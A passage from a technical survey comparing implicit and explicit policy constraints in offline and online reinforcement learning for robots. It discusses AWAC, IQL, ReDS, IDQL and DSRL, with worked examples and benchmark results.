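2. Draw a batch and move the critic towards the usual Bellman target.
3. Compute the advantage of each stored action.
4. Adjust the actor to raise the weighted log-probability of the stored actions.
5. Once a set number of offline updates is complete, also let the robot act, and add its new trajectories to the buffer before returning to step 2.

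Online training uses the same loss and doesn't require refitting a model, although the new trajectories gradually change the πβ that the policy imitates. Nair and colleagues used λ = 0.3 for manipulation and λ = 1 for simulated locomotion. They note that adjusting λ automatically to meet a chosen ε would require access to πβ. This is a drawback of the implicit approach, which also can't measure how far the policy has moved because it never computes the divergence.

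The exponential makes the update sensitive to the scale of the advantages. In the drawer task, where each step gives a reward of −1, an action that shortens the task by about one step has an advantage near 1 and, at λ = 0.3, a weight of 28. An advantage of 3 gives a weight of about 22,000, so a single transition could dominate a batch. Related methods cap the weight; Wang and colleagues, for example, cap it at 20. All actions that reach the cap get the same weight, even if some have higher advantages than others.

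Step 2 also has a weakness because the next action a′ still comes from the policy. If a Gaussian actor assigns probability to actions between the recorded ones, the critic's target includes value estimates that no data support.

### A simulated hand and three physical robots

Nair and colleagues first tested AWAC on a simulated five-fingered hand with three tasks: turning a pen to a given orientation, unlatching and opening a door, and carrying a ball to a target. The reward depended only on success. For each task, they had 25 human demonstrations and generated 500 more trajectories by running a policy cloned from those demonstrations. A policy cloned from all this data succeeded 76% of the time on the pen task, 0% on the door and 1% on the ball.

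AWAC solved the pen task within 120,000 online steps, or 20 minutes of real time. The other two tasks are stronger evidence, because cloning alone already succeeded three times out of four on the pen task. AWAC reached 95% success on the door task after 800,000 steps and 54% on the ball task after 4 million, which is about 11 hours at the same rate. Most of the other methods could not solve these two tasks in the time allowed, including AWR, a close relative of AWAC that estimates advantages from observed returns. ABM, which uses similar weights but fits a behaviour model, made some progress.

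AWAC sometimes improved substantially online even when its offline data was poor. When it was first trained on D4RL's random-action data, 500,000 online steps raised its score from 9.6 to 62.8 on the one-legged hopper, but only from 5.1 to 11.7 on the two-legged walker.

The physical tests used three robots, with a mechanism that reset each task automatically so that training could run unattended.

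| Robot and task | Numbers per action | Demonstrations | Attempts by a cloned policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-fingered claw turns a valve by 180° | 9 | 10 | 200 | Success only |
| Sawyer arm hooks a drawer open | 3 | 10 | 500 | Success only |
| Four-fingered hand on an arm moves an object to a target | 19 | 19 | 50 | Distances from hand to object and object to target |

For the claw and the four-fingered hand, a person recorded the demonstrations by moving the robot's joints directly. The experiments compared AWAC with behaviour cloning and two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that does not constrain the policy to stay close to the data. One version had a pretrained policy and the recordings in its buffer, and the other had an added imitation loss. After offline training, AWAC performed about as well as the best of these methods on each robot. It then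 improved steadily during practice, while the others improved slowly or not at all.

These experiments showed in 2020 that one update rule could serve both offline training and online fine-tuning on real hardware. They are less useful for comparing constraints. Nair and colleagues give learning curves for the robots but no final success rates, and because physical experiments take so long, they did not test any method with a fitted behaviour model on the robots.

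### Earlier and parallel versions

*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (REPS; Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) used the exponential weight before AWAC. It limits the divergence between the state-action pairs a new policy would produce and those in the data. For a chosen divergence limit ε, the algorithm finds the temperature λ and the value function together by minimising a single convex function. In simulated table tennis, the policy selected among ready-made strokes. From an initial success rate of about 24%, learning often stalled at around 39%, while a better initial policy led to as much as 59%. This dependence on the initial policy is expected, because REPS reweights actions the robot has already tried.

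*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR; Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) made the idea simple enough for large networks. It keeps λ constant, caps the weights and reduces training to two regressions, one for the value function and one for the policy. The derivation treats the buffer as a mixture of all past policies. The advantage is R − V(s), where R is the recorded return that followed the action, smoothed with value estimates, and V is the average value under that mixture.

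AWAC replaces R with a critic for the current policy. According to *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), this makes better use of old data. It also removes a bias towards lucky outcomes, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a choice between two levers. The first gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always gives 0.9. Two thirds of the recordings pull the first lever. With weights based on returns, the first lever's total weight is proportional to e^(1/λ) + 1 and the second's to e^(0.9/λ), so the policy prefers the worse lever at every temperature λ. A perfect critic values the levers at 0.5 and 0.9, which makes the total weights proportional to 2e^(0.5/λ) and e^(0.9/λ). The policy then prefers the better lever only if λ is below about 0.58. Above that, it still prefers the first lever because that lever is more common in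 the data.

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same exponential with a different reference. It draws fresh actions from the current policy, weights them by exp(Q/λ) and trains the policy to imitate the weighted sample. It computes λ from a chosen ε, as in REPS, and adds a second KL limit to the imitation step. Drawing fresh actions lets MPO find ones that the recordings lack, but it offers little protection on a fixed dataset, because the critic has to score actions that the data doesn't contain. Nair and colleagues saw no improvement in most of their environments when they adapted their own code to resemble MPO, but they had no public implementation to check it against.

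Critic regularized regression (CRR), by Wang and colleagues, appeared at about the same time as AWAC, and its exponential version has the same actor update. Wang and colleagues also tested a binary weight, which is 1 for actions with a positive advantage and 0 for the rest. In the three-action example, the binary weight gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, with a divergence of 0.92 nats and an expected advantage of 0.75. At the same divergence, exponential weights (λ ≈ 0.55) give an expected advantage of 1.01, because they also depend on how much better one action is than another.

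That calculation assumes correct advantages, and in the experiments neither version was always better. On a simple pole-balancing task, binary weights scored 860, exponential weights 664 and plain cloning 386. On a running humanoid, exponential weights scored 586, binary weights 412 and cloning 382. Wang and colleagues suggest that exponential weights copy too many mediocre actions on easy tasks, while the binary filter leaves too little data on hard ones; for the humanoid, it kept only 10 to 12% of the actions. All the CRR policies also resampled their actions by estimated value at execution time, so the weights don't account for the whole gain over cloning.

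### A critic that evaluates only recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), keeps the weighted imitation but is designed to train the critic without evaluating unrecorded actions. It aims to estimate the value of the best action that the data support. Taking a′ from the recording would also avoid unrecorded actions, but the critic would then learn the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes.

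It does so with a separate network V(s), trained by expectile regression. For each recorded pair, let u = Q(s,a) − V(s). The loss is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary squared error, and V becomes an average. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, which raises V towards the best recorded actions. For the three actions above, with values of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 relative to the average, V is 0 at τ = 0.5, 0.26 at τ = 0.7, 0.67 at τ = 0.9 and 1.36 at τ = 0.99. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among supported actions.

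The critic then moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γV(s′).

The target no longer includes the policy's next action a′. If expectile regression were applied directly to r + γQ(s′,a′), a high target might reflect a lucky transition rather than a good action. Using two networks guards against this because V takes the expectile over actions only, while Q averages over the next states. Since a continuous state rarely has more than one recorded action, the method relies on the network to generalize across similar states.

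Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small maze and a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Learning the value of this mostly random behaviour produced estimates that fell quickly with distance from the goal, which led to a poor policy. With τ = 0.95, IQL's estimates were close to the optimal values.

The actor update is AWAC's, with weights exp((Q − V)/λ) capped at 100. (The paper writes β for 1/λ, so its β = 3 means λ ≈ 0.33.) Within a state, the higher V divides every action's weight by the same factor, so it doesn't change the preferences among actions, and any difference in them comes from Q. The actor doesn't affect the critic, so an engineer can train the actor after the critic, or alongside it when the robot is practising.

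On D4RL's nine locomotion datasets, IQL scored 692 in total, against 451 for AWAC and 677 for TD3+BC. On six mazes that require joining pieces of different trajectories, IQL scored more than twice as much as either, with 378 against 108 for AWAC and 164 for TD3+BC. A million steps of online fine-tuning raised IQL's maze total from 370 to 474 but left AWAC's at 108. AWAC started at or near zero on four of the six mazes, so it had few successes to imitate.

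The same experiments cast some doubt on AWAC's original results. When Kostrikov and colleagues ran AWAC on the three simulated hand tasks, it scored 70 on the pen, 30 on the door and 3 on the ball after a million steps. Nair and colleagues had reported 98% on the pen and 95% on the door after 800,000 steps. The original ball run lasted four times as long, which may explain the lower ball score but can't explain the door score. Ashvin Nair co-wrote both papers, so a simple misunderstanding of the method is unlikely, and the gap suggests that AWAC is sensitive to implementation details.

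### What the weights leave unused

Even with a good critic, weighted imitation uses only the critic's values at the recorded actions. In the earlier example, the recorded velocities were 0, 0.2 and 0.8. If the critic correctly places the best velocity at 0.9, TD3+BC can follow the critic's slope beyond 0.8, but the target of weighted imitation never exceeds 0.8, however low the temperature.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained different actors from the same critics to measure how much performance exponential weighting loses. An actor that follows the critic's slope with an imitation penalty, much like TD3+BC, matched or beat exponential weighting in 15 of 16 settings, with both methods tuned separately for each setting. On a simulated runner with varied data, it scored 101 to exponential weighting's 71 with IQL's critic,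 and 131 to 78 with a simpler critic. On the hopper, the two were about equal. All these tests used fixed datasets.

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights but changes the actions to imitate. An auxiliary policy first improves each recorded action within a limited neighbourhood, and the actor then imitates the improved action. In the example, the target could move from 0.8 to 0.9, but this requires relying on the critic's estimates slightly outside the data.

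Robot engineers still use weighted imitation, partly because it fits almost any policy. The term log πθ(a|s) is an imitation loss, so a flow policy can replace it with its own training loss, multiplied by the same weight. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) combines IQL's critic with a weighted cloning loss. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) applies weighted imitation to a large pretrained model that controls a two-armed robot, and gives zero weight to every sample from a failed online attempt.

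The weight can be applied when sampling the data instead of in the loss. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning system for folding garments, samples each video frame with a probability proportional to exp(A), after limiting A to the range from −2 to 2. The best frames are then about 55 times as likely to enter a batch as the worst, so the computer rarely decodes images that would hardly affect the policy. The same network also predicts the type of garment and the chance of success, and sampling good actions more often would bias those predictions. Training therefore divides the losses for those predictions, but not the action loss, by each frame's sampling probability.

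## Whether implicit constraints fine-tune better than explicit ones

Nair and colleagues designed AWAC because they believed that explicit constraints hinder a policy's improvement during online fine-tuning. Their evidence comes mainly from one explicit method on one simulated task. Explicit penalties performed better in most later comparisons, but few of these included online fine-tuning.

### The argument for implicit constraints

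Nair and colleagues reason as follows:

1. An explicit constraint measures the distance to the behaviour policy, so the program must fit a model of that policy.
2. During fine-tuning, the model has to keep up with a buffer that mixes old recordings and new attempts, and its fit gets worse.
3. A badly fitting model makes the constraint too tight, so the policy improves slowly.
4. Weighted imitation needs only samples from the buffer, so it avoids the problem and improves faster.

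The evidence comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The dataset held 15 demonstrations from an expert policy and 100 trajectories from a policy cloned from those demonstrations. The expert's average return was 9,962, while a policy cloned from all the data reached 4,524, which left plenty of room for improvement.

SAC, which has no constraint, learned about as fast with the recordings in its buffer as it did from scratch, and when it started from a cloned policy, its performance fell as soon as practice began. BEAR, which limits the MMD to a fitted behaviour model, started the online stage with much better performance but then improved very slowly. A version of BEAR with a looser limit had the same initial drop as SAC. The log-likelihood that the fitted behaviour models assigned to the data fell as new attempts entered the buffer, which Nair and colleagues present as "potentially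 explaining" the slow improvement.

### Weak points in the argument

Some explicit constraints, such as those in TD3+BC and ReBRAC, need no behaviour model because they compare the policy's action directly with the recorded one. Others, such as SPOT's, use a model that is fitted once and then frozen, so new data cannot make it worse. Prudencio and colleagues repeat the advice to fine-tune with implicit methods, but they count any method that works from samples as implicit, including TD3+BC and BEAR. By that definition, AWAC and BEAR are both implicit, so AWAC's advantage over BEAR does not show that implicit methods fine-tune better than explicit ones.

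The falling likelihood on HalfCheetah is also ambiguous, because it may reflect a worse fit, more varied data or both. More varied data are harder to predict, so they lower the likelihood even when the model fits perfectly. For example, if the actions recorded in some state have a standard deviation of 0.1 and new attempts widen it to 0.2, the average log-likelihood of a Gaussian model that fits perfectly both times falls by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

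A poor fit does not always tighten the constraint, either. Suppose the old actions centre on 0 with a spread of 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.3 with the same spread. A model fitted only to the old actions gives D_KL(π‖πβ) = 4.5 nats, which would stop almost any policy. If half the buffer now comes from the new policy, the true divergence is 0.53 nats, and a single Gaussian refitted to the whole buffer gives 0.59. In this example, nearly all the error comes from using an outdated model, since the refitted Gaussian has the wrong shape but overstates the divergence by only 0.06 nats.

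Results in the same paper's appendix make the explanation less convincing. BRAC also fits a behaviour model to the buffer, yet it matched AWAC on HalfCheetah, as did SAC with an added cloning loss. BRAC's penalty may have been weak, though, because Nair and colleagues note that BRAC behaved much like SAC at the settings that worked. AWR has an implicit constraint, but it was roughly ten times slower than the off-policy actor-critic methods because it doesn't train a critic for the current policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no behaviour model, since it lowers the critic's values for the policy's own actions and raises them for recorded ones. It matched AWAC offline but then failed to improve online.

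BEAR may also have been slow because its penalty weight kept rising. Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that this happens at the recommended limit even on fixed data. Nair and colleagues tried a range of limits and kept the best, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. BEAR and AWAC differ in their distance measure, actor update and use of a behaviour model, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the behaviour model.

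AWAC still has a good practical record. It matched or beat every other method on all three simulated locomotion tasks, and no other method did well on all of them. The D4RL comparison is between AWAC after 500,000 online steps and BEAR after offline training only, because online training did not improve BEAR and often made it worse. With data from a half-trained hopper, AWAC rose from 72 to 91, while BEAR scored 48. On the three expert datasets, however, BEAR scored within about three points of AWAC, even though only AWAC had trained online.

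### Different actors trained from the same critic

Park and colleagues found that an explicit cloning penalty matched or beat exponential weights in 15 of 16 settings. This comparison is cleaner because both actors learned from the same finished critics. The explicit actor maximised E[Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s)], where μ(s) is the policy's mean action.

The 16 settings combine eight environments with two ways of training the critic. In each setting, Park and colleagues varied the amount of data separately for the critic and the actor, and tuned the temperature or penalty weight for each combination. This took 15,488 runs, including runs for a third way of choosing actions. The scores below are averages over all the data amounts. "Behaviour" means a critic that estimates the value of the behaviour policy.

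| Task | Critic | Exponential weights | Critic's slope with cloning penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 |
| Walker, exploratory data | Behaviour | 94 | 193 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, any goal | Behaviour | 37 | 58 |
| Arm in a kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 |
| Walker, half-trained policy's data | IQL | 73 | 81 |
| Arm rearranging objects, from images | IQL | 23 | 20 |

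The gap is largest on exploratory data, which contain many different actions and few good ones. It is small when the data come from a reasonably skilled policy, and exponentially weighted imitation did better only on image-based rearranging. In the maze with any goal, weighted imitation gained more from extra data for the actor than for the critic at every temperature. With a moderate penalty weight, the explicit actor gained from both. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers should never use weighted imitation.

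That advice goes beyond what the experiment tested, which was limited to fixed datasets, continuous actions and critics that did not depend on the actor. In AWAC, the actor supplies the next action in the Bellman target, and during fine-tuning it also determines what data the robot collects. Park and colleagues did fine-tune one implicit method, IQL, online on six D4RL tasks, but they did not run an explicit method for comparison. In many of the tasks, IQL's actions became closer to an expert's in the states it visited, while its accuracy on states in the original dataset hardly changed. Online fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly by covering new states.

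### Why the same optimum leads to different policies

AWAC and an explicit KL penalty have the same optimal policy, π\*, but fit the network to it using opposite directions of the KL divergence. AWAC's direction forces the network to cover every action that π\* takes, while the direction used by the explicit penalty allows it to concentrate on one peak. Park and colleagues describe their explicit actor as a mixture of the two, because its value term pushes the policy toward a peak while its cloning term makes it cover the data.

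The weights can also leave the actor learning from very few samples. The effective number of samples in a batch is (Σw)²/Σw². Suppose 98 of 100 recorded actions have an advantage of 0 and the other two have an advantage of 2. At λ = 1 the effective number is 61, but at AWAC's robot setting of λ = 0.3 it is 2.3, so two actions determine almost the whole update. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues found that weighted imitation with sharp weights severely overfitted a maze dataset of 100,000 transitions. Raising the temperature spreads the weight over more samples, but it also moves the policy back towards plain imitation.

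A large network may remove the effect of the weighting entirely. Exponential weights are always positive, so every update raises the probability of the recorded action, even a bad one. If each state appears once in the data and the network can memorise every state-action pair, it fits each recorded action perfectly whether the weight is 0.1 or 10, which gives the same result as ordinary behaviour cloning. This is a limiting case, because in practice training ends earlier and the network generalises across similar states.

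Finally, the explicit actor uses the critic's gradient, which weighted imitation ignores. Park and colleagues tested how much this matters by shifting each action of trained IQL policies at run time from a to a + β∇Q(s,a), where β is a small step size. This improved performance on many of eight tasks without retraining, so the critic contained useful information that the policy had not learned.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Generative Trajectory Policies* (2025) argues for weighted imitation because following the critic's gradient can lead the policy towards actions the data doesn't support. The paper adds that combining a value term with an imitation term requires careful tuning, because either gradient can overwhelm the other. Park and colleagues nevertheless found the explicit actor to be better with a fixed dataset, where the risk of unsupported actions should be greatest because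 nothing corrects the critic. The balance could be different on a physical robot, which has to make real mistakes before the critic is corrected.

### The same comparison with flow policies

If the Gaussian's single peak were the main problem, a flow policy should rescue weighted imitation. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, compared three ways of training flow-based policies, with the same code and network architecture and separate tuning for each method:

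- FAWAC is AWAC with a flow policy, so it multiplies the flow-matching loss by the exponential weight.
- FBRAC adds the flow-matching loss as a penalty and follows the critic's slope back through all the steps that turn noise into an action.
- FQL trains one flow policy μθ by plain imitation. A separate network μω turns noise z into an action in a single step, and maximises E[Q(s, μω(s,z)) − α‖μω(s,z) − μθ(s,z)‖²].

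FQL's penalty is explicit and at least as large as the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. Using a single step avoids sending gradients through a long chain of steps, which is slow and often unstable. The first row below averages ten groups of five OGBench tasks.

| Tasks | FAWAC | FBRAC | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, 50 tasks | 16.0 | 28.6 | 43.8 |
| D4RL mazes, 6 tasks | 44 | 64 | 84 |
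| D4RL simulated hand, 12 tasks | 48 | 50 | 52 |

FBRAC beat FAWAC in nine of the ten OGBench groups and trailed 79 to 81 in the tenth. A flow policy can represent both peaks of π\*, so the direction of the KL projection should matter little here. FAWAC more likely did worse because it had few effective samples and did not use the critic's slope. Some of the gap may also come from the critics, because each actor supplied the next actions for its own critic.

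In the online stage, Park, Li and Levine added new transitions to the dataset and continued with the same losses. FQL had the best fine-tuning results over 15 tasks, ahead of IQL, ReBRAC and two methods designed for learning online with prior data. FQL continually refitted its imitation policy to a growing mixture of old and new data, which should have slowed it down according to the argument for AWAC. But the online comparison didn't include FAWAC, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint type.

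Explicit methods also have failures. *Q-Flow* (2026) reports results from a million steps of online practice on five OGBench tasks. FBRAC failed on long tasks such as a large puzzle, which the paper attributes to unstable gradients, and FQL struggled to control a humanoid with many joints. The paper's own flow method beat FQL by 23 percentage points on average. According to *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), weighted imitation is easier to implement, while following the critic's gradient makes better use of the critic but adds complexity.

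### An obstacle with a way round on each side

Suppose demonstrators steer left of an obstacle (a = −0.5) or right of it (a = 0.5) equally often, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. Any action between −0.3 and 0.3 causes a collision. If both sides are equally good, all the recordings have the same exponential weight. A Gaussian policy fitted to them has a mean of 0, which is straight at the obstacle, and a standard deviation of 0.51, so about 44% of its sampled actions cause a collision.

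A higher advantage on one side helps only if the temperature λ is low enough. If the advantage is 1 higher for actions on the right than for those on the left, the mean moves to 0.23 at λ = 1, where the robot still collides, and to 0.47 at λ = 0.3.

Practice corrects the critic but may not correct this policy. After some collisions, the critic assigns low values to the actions near 0 in the buffer, so AWAC gives them almost no weight. But the left and right recordings still average to 0, so the policy keeps aiming at the obstacle as long as the two sides remain equally good.

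TD3+BC makes the same mistake at first because its squared penalty is smallest at the midpoint, but its actor also uses the critic's value there. Suppose that after the collisions the critic's value is −20 at the midpoint and 0 at either side. With w = 0.05, the actor's objective, apart from a constant, is −1 at the midpoint and −0.25 at either side, so the policy moves to one side. Before any collisions, the critic has no data at the midpoint, so TD3+BC is no safer than AWAC.

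The effect of an explicit KL penalty depends on the behaviour model. For a policy with a spread of 0.1 and an accurate model with two peaks, D_KL(π‖πβ) is about 9 nats at the midpoint, where the obstacle is, and 0.69 at either side, so the penalty steers the policy away from the obstacle. If the model is a single Gaussian, the divergence is 1.15 nats at the midpoint and 1.63 at the sides, so the penalty steers the policy towards the obstacle. Prudencio and colleagues warn that constraints can "fail dramatically" when a model with one peak is fitted to data with several.

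A Gaussian policy that settles on one side avoids the collision but may never try the other. Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* that this limits exploration, since the policy can overlook a better region. FQL can keep both routes because it compares two actions generated from the same noise. When that noise leads to the left route, the policy's action is compared only with a left-hand action.

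### Data that vary in some states and not in others

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, studied data in which behaviour is consistent in some states and varied in others. Almost all drivers stop at a red light, for example, but they merge onto a motorway in many ways, some of them bad. A good policy should stay close to the data at the light and depart from it when merging, but a single penalty weight or temperature applies to both.

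One experiment used a maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms, with a reward only at the goal. In the hallways, every recorded action leads towards the goal. In the rooms, most lead away from it; where the exit is downwards, 80% go up. Even when tuned using online trials, neither AWR nor CQL reached the goal at any setting. Strong constraints kept the policies wandering in the rooms, while weak ones let them hit the walls of the hallways.

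A rough calculation shows why one temperature is not enough. Suppose the correct action in a room has a frequency of 5%, against 80% for the wrong one. If the current value is 0.8 and γ = 0.99, a step in the wrong direction puts the agent two steps behind, which lowers the value by only about 0.016. To make the two actions equally likely, the exponential weights must multiply the correct action's relative probability by 16, which requires λ to be about 0.006. But at that temperature, a critic error of 0.05 multiplies a weight by several thousand, in the hallways as well as the rooms.

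Singh and colleagues measure this unevenness by comparing pairs of states that the policy visits:

C_diff = E[(√(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)))²].

D(s) is the divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy in state s, and μ(s) is how often s occurs in the data. If all states are equally common, C_diff is small when the policy diverges from the behaviour policy equally in every state, even if it diverges a lot. The paper proves that when C_diff is large, even the best single penalty weight may allow little improvement without a greater risk of performing worse than the behaviour policy.

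Their remedy, ReDS, modifies CQL. Ordinary CQL raises the critic's values for all recorded actions, including bad ones. ReDS trains a second policy by imitation with weights exp(−A/τ), which reverse the usual sign, so that it learns actions that are common in the data but poor. The critic's loss then lowers the values of both those actions and the current policy's actions. The policy can therefore avoid the common mistakes in a room and favor the rare good action, while the constraint stays tight in a hallway, where the data contain only one action. ReDS succeeded in 80% of attempts at the maze.

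ReDS also helped most on larger tasks with uneven data. On the most uneven dataset, a WidowX robot arm sorting objects into bins succeeded 23.1% of the time with ReDS, compared with 6.1% with CQL. On a more uniform dataset, the rates were 31.4% and 31.2%. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot and uneven data, ReDS scored 73, CQL 55 and IQL 44. BEAR scored 0, although it was designed to constrain only the support. Singh and colleagues used BEAR's settings from the standard version of the maze, so that result may partly reflect tuning.

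By their measure, divergence varies far less across states in the standard D4RL mazes than in their own, with a standard deviation of 2 compared with 18 for the most uneven maze data. This may explain why Wu, Tucker and Nachum saw no benefit from matching only the support. It also means that good benchmark scores do not show that a single limit will work on mixed recordings from several people. The ReDS tests involved no online training, but a fine-tuning buffer could become similarly uneven, because new attempts differ most from the old recordings in states where the policy has changed most.

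## Policies that can only select or adjust pretrained actions

In the maze of hallways and rooms, no single temperature or penalty weight could suit both, because the recorded behaviour was consistent in the hallways and varied in the rooms. A generator that imitates the recordings reproduces this difference. Nearly all the actions it produces in a hallway lead towards the goal, while those it produces in a room vary. Restricting the robot to the generator's outputs therefore constrains it tightly in the hallways and loosely in the rooms, without tuning for each state.

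A flow or diffusion policy G(a|s), trained by plain imitation, supplies the actions, and reinforcement learning trains only the part that selects, steers or corrects them. This structure constrains the policy without the distance penalty of an explicit constraint or the weighted imitation of an implicit one. In BCQ, an early example, the critic chooses among slightly corrected samples from a VAE.

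### Choosing the best of several samples

Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, keep IQL's critic but replace its Gaussian actor with a diffusion policy G. At every step the robot draws N actions from G and executes

π(s) = the aᵢ with the highest Q(s,aᵢ), where a₁, …, a_N come from G(·|s).

IFQL is the same method with a flow policy. The robot can take only actions that the generator produces, and N sets how far the chosen action can depart from the generator's usual behaviour.

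Hansen-Estruch and colleagues show that IQL's V(s) is the average value under a policy that weights each action's frequency by τ if the action is better than V(s) and by 1 − τ if it is worse. In the earlier example of three recorded actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 at τ = 0.9. They also tried sampling from this policy, but it worked less well than taking the highest-valued action, most likely because it still sometimes picks a poor action.

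Selection depends only on how the critic ranks the samples, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which action is selected. Selecting by rank also helps in the rooms of the maze, where exponential weights needed a very low temperature to favour the rare correct action. If 5% of samples are that action, a set of 32 includes it 81% of the time, and it is selected if the critic ranks it first, even by a small margin.

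On D4RL, IDQL scored 739 in total on the nine locomotion datasets and 475 on the six mazes, compared with 692 and 378 for IQL. Diffusion Q-learning, which sends the critic's gradient back through all the diffusion steps, scored higher than IDQL on locomotion (791) and lower on the mazes (419). It also needed more tuning. When each method used one setting for all the locomotion tasks and one for all the mazes, the combined totals were 1,151 for IDQL, 998 for IQL and 957 for diffusion Q-learning.

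Online fine-tuning with a frozen generator raised IDQL's total maze score from 460 to 559, well above IQL's 474. RLPD, which starts from scratch with the recorded data in its replay buffer, finished slightly higher, at 571. The main benefit of the pretrained generator in these mazes was therefore that the robot failed less early in training. On the simulated hand tasks, IDQL's online fine-tuning did not work well, and Hansen-Estruch and colleagues suspect that too much pretraining was the cause.

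### A ceiling on the divergence

The divergence between best-of-N selection and its generator has an upper limit that does not depend on the critic. To derive it, assume that no two samples have the same value, and let F(a) be the probability that a fresh sample from G has a lower Q than a. For a to win, one of the N samples must be a and the other N − 1 must rank below it. The selected action therefore has the density

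π(a|s) = N F(a)^(N−1) G(a|s),

and its divergence from the generator is

D_KL(π‖G) = E[log(π(a|s)/G(a|s))] = log N + (N−1) E[log F(a)], with a from π.

For an ordinary sample from G, F is equally likely to take any value u between 0 and 1, because it is simply the sample's rank as a fraction. For the winner, u has the density N u^(N−1), so

E[log F(a)] = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du = −1/N

and

D_KL(π‖G) = log N − (N−1)/N.

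The formula does not depend on Q, so with N = 32 the divergence is 3.47 − 0.97 = 2.50 nats whether the critic ranks the actions perfectly or exactly backwards. It is 0.64 nats with N = 4 and 3.86 nats with N = 128. Ties between samples make the divergence smaller, so the formula gives the maximum. Because F is never above 1, no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the generator.

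Methods that follow the critic's gradient have no such limit on divergence. Under TD3+BC's penalty, the action moves in proportion to the critic's slope. Shifting a Gaussian with standard deviation σ by a distance x gives a divergence of x²/(2σ²), which is 12.5 nats for a shift of 0.5 at σ = 0.1. Doubling the critic's slope therefore doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, until the action reaches the robot's physical limits.

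Even with a ceiling of 2.50 nats, the policy can make serious mistakes. In the obstacle example, the recorded actions centre on −0.5 and 0.5, and any action between −0.3 and 0.3 causes a collision. An accurate generator produces a colliding action about 2.3% of the time. If the critic wrongly ranks these actions highest, the robot executes one whenever the samples include one, which happens in 52% of decisions at N = 32 and 9% at N = 4.

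The ceiling also limits only the distance from the generator, which may itself fit the data poorly. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a simple diffusion network produced many outliers, which a critic can overvalue. Raising N with that network lowered scores, especially in the mazes. With a larger, better regularised network, raising N improved locomotion scores and made little difference in the mazes.

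### Steering the noise

A flow policy turns a noise vector z into an action by fixed steps, so choosing the noise is a way of choosing the action. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, call their method DSRL. It leaves the generator frozen and trains a small network π_z to pick the noise:

a = G(s,z), with z from π_z(·|s) and every coordinate of z between −b and b.

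Treating the generator as part of the robot and the noise as the action allows an ordinary actor-critic method to train the small network. Training requires running the generator but not accessing its weights.

The main version of DSRL uses two critics. One learns the value of actions from the buffer in the usual way, so it can use old recordings. The other learns the value of noise vectors by matching the first critic's estimates for the actions the generator produces from them. Many noise vectors lead to nearly the same action, so executing that action once provides information about all of them. On a Robomimic task, this design needed half as much experience as a single critic trained on noise alone.

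The bound b on the noise z limits how far DSRL can move an action from the generator's mean. If the generator's actions in some state form a bell curve with mean m and spread σ, then a = m + σz, and DSRL can choose any action from m − bσ to m + bσ. With b = 1.5 and a spread of 0.1, the action can move 0.15 in either direction. Where the demonstrators always did the same thing and the spread is 0.01, it can move 0.015. Wagenmaker and colleagues generally use a b between 1 and 3 for online learning and between 0.5 and 1.5 for fixed data, because larger noise values were rare in the generator's training and it may respond to them unpredictably.

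Within that range, DSRL may choose the same noise every time, so it restricts which actions the robot can take but not how often it takes each one, and its KL divergence from the generator is unbounded. A flow policy also maps noise to actions continuously, so some noise must produce actions between two peaks. In the obstacle example, noise values between about −0.03 and 0.03 do this. Random noise rarely falls in that interval, but a noise policy with a bad critic could choose it at every step.

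DSRL learns quickly. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 10 demonstrations of a physical Franka arm putting a cube in a bowl, and it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9. RLPD, with the same demonstrations in its buffer, succeeded in none, even when a person intervened to correct it.

The offline results on ten OGBench tasks are more surprising. The flow policy alone succeeded 0.3% of the time on average, and steering it with DSRL, without changing its weights, raised this to 38%. A policy that almost never completes a task can evidently still produce most of the actions the task requires. FQL averaged 39%, ReBRAC 30% and IFQL 22%, but the comparison slightly favours DSRL, which used ten critics while the other methods used two.

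Other work simplifies steering or combines it with selection. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) searches for one noise vector to use in every state, so it needs no extra network. *OGPO* (2026) tests a version of DSRL that draws several noise vectors from the steering policy and keeps the one with the highest critic score.

### Adding a bounded correction

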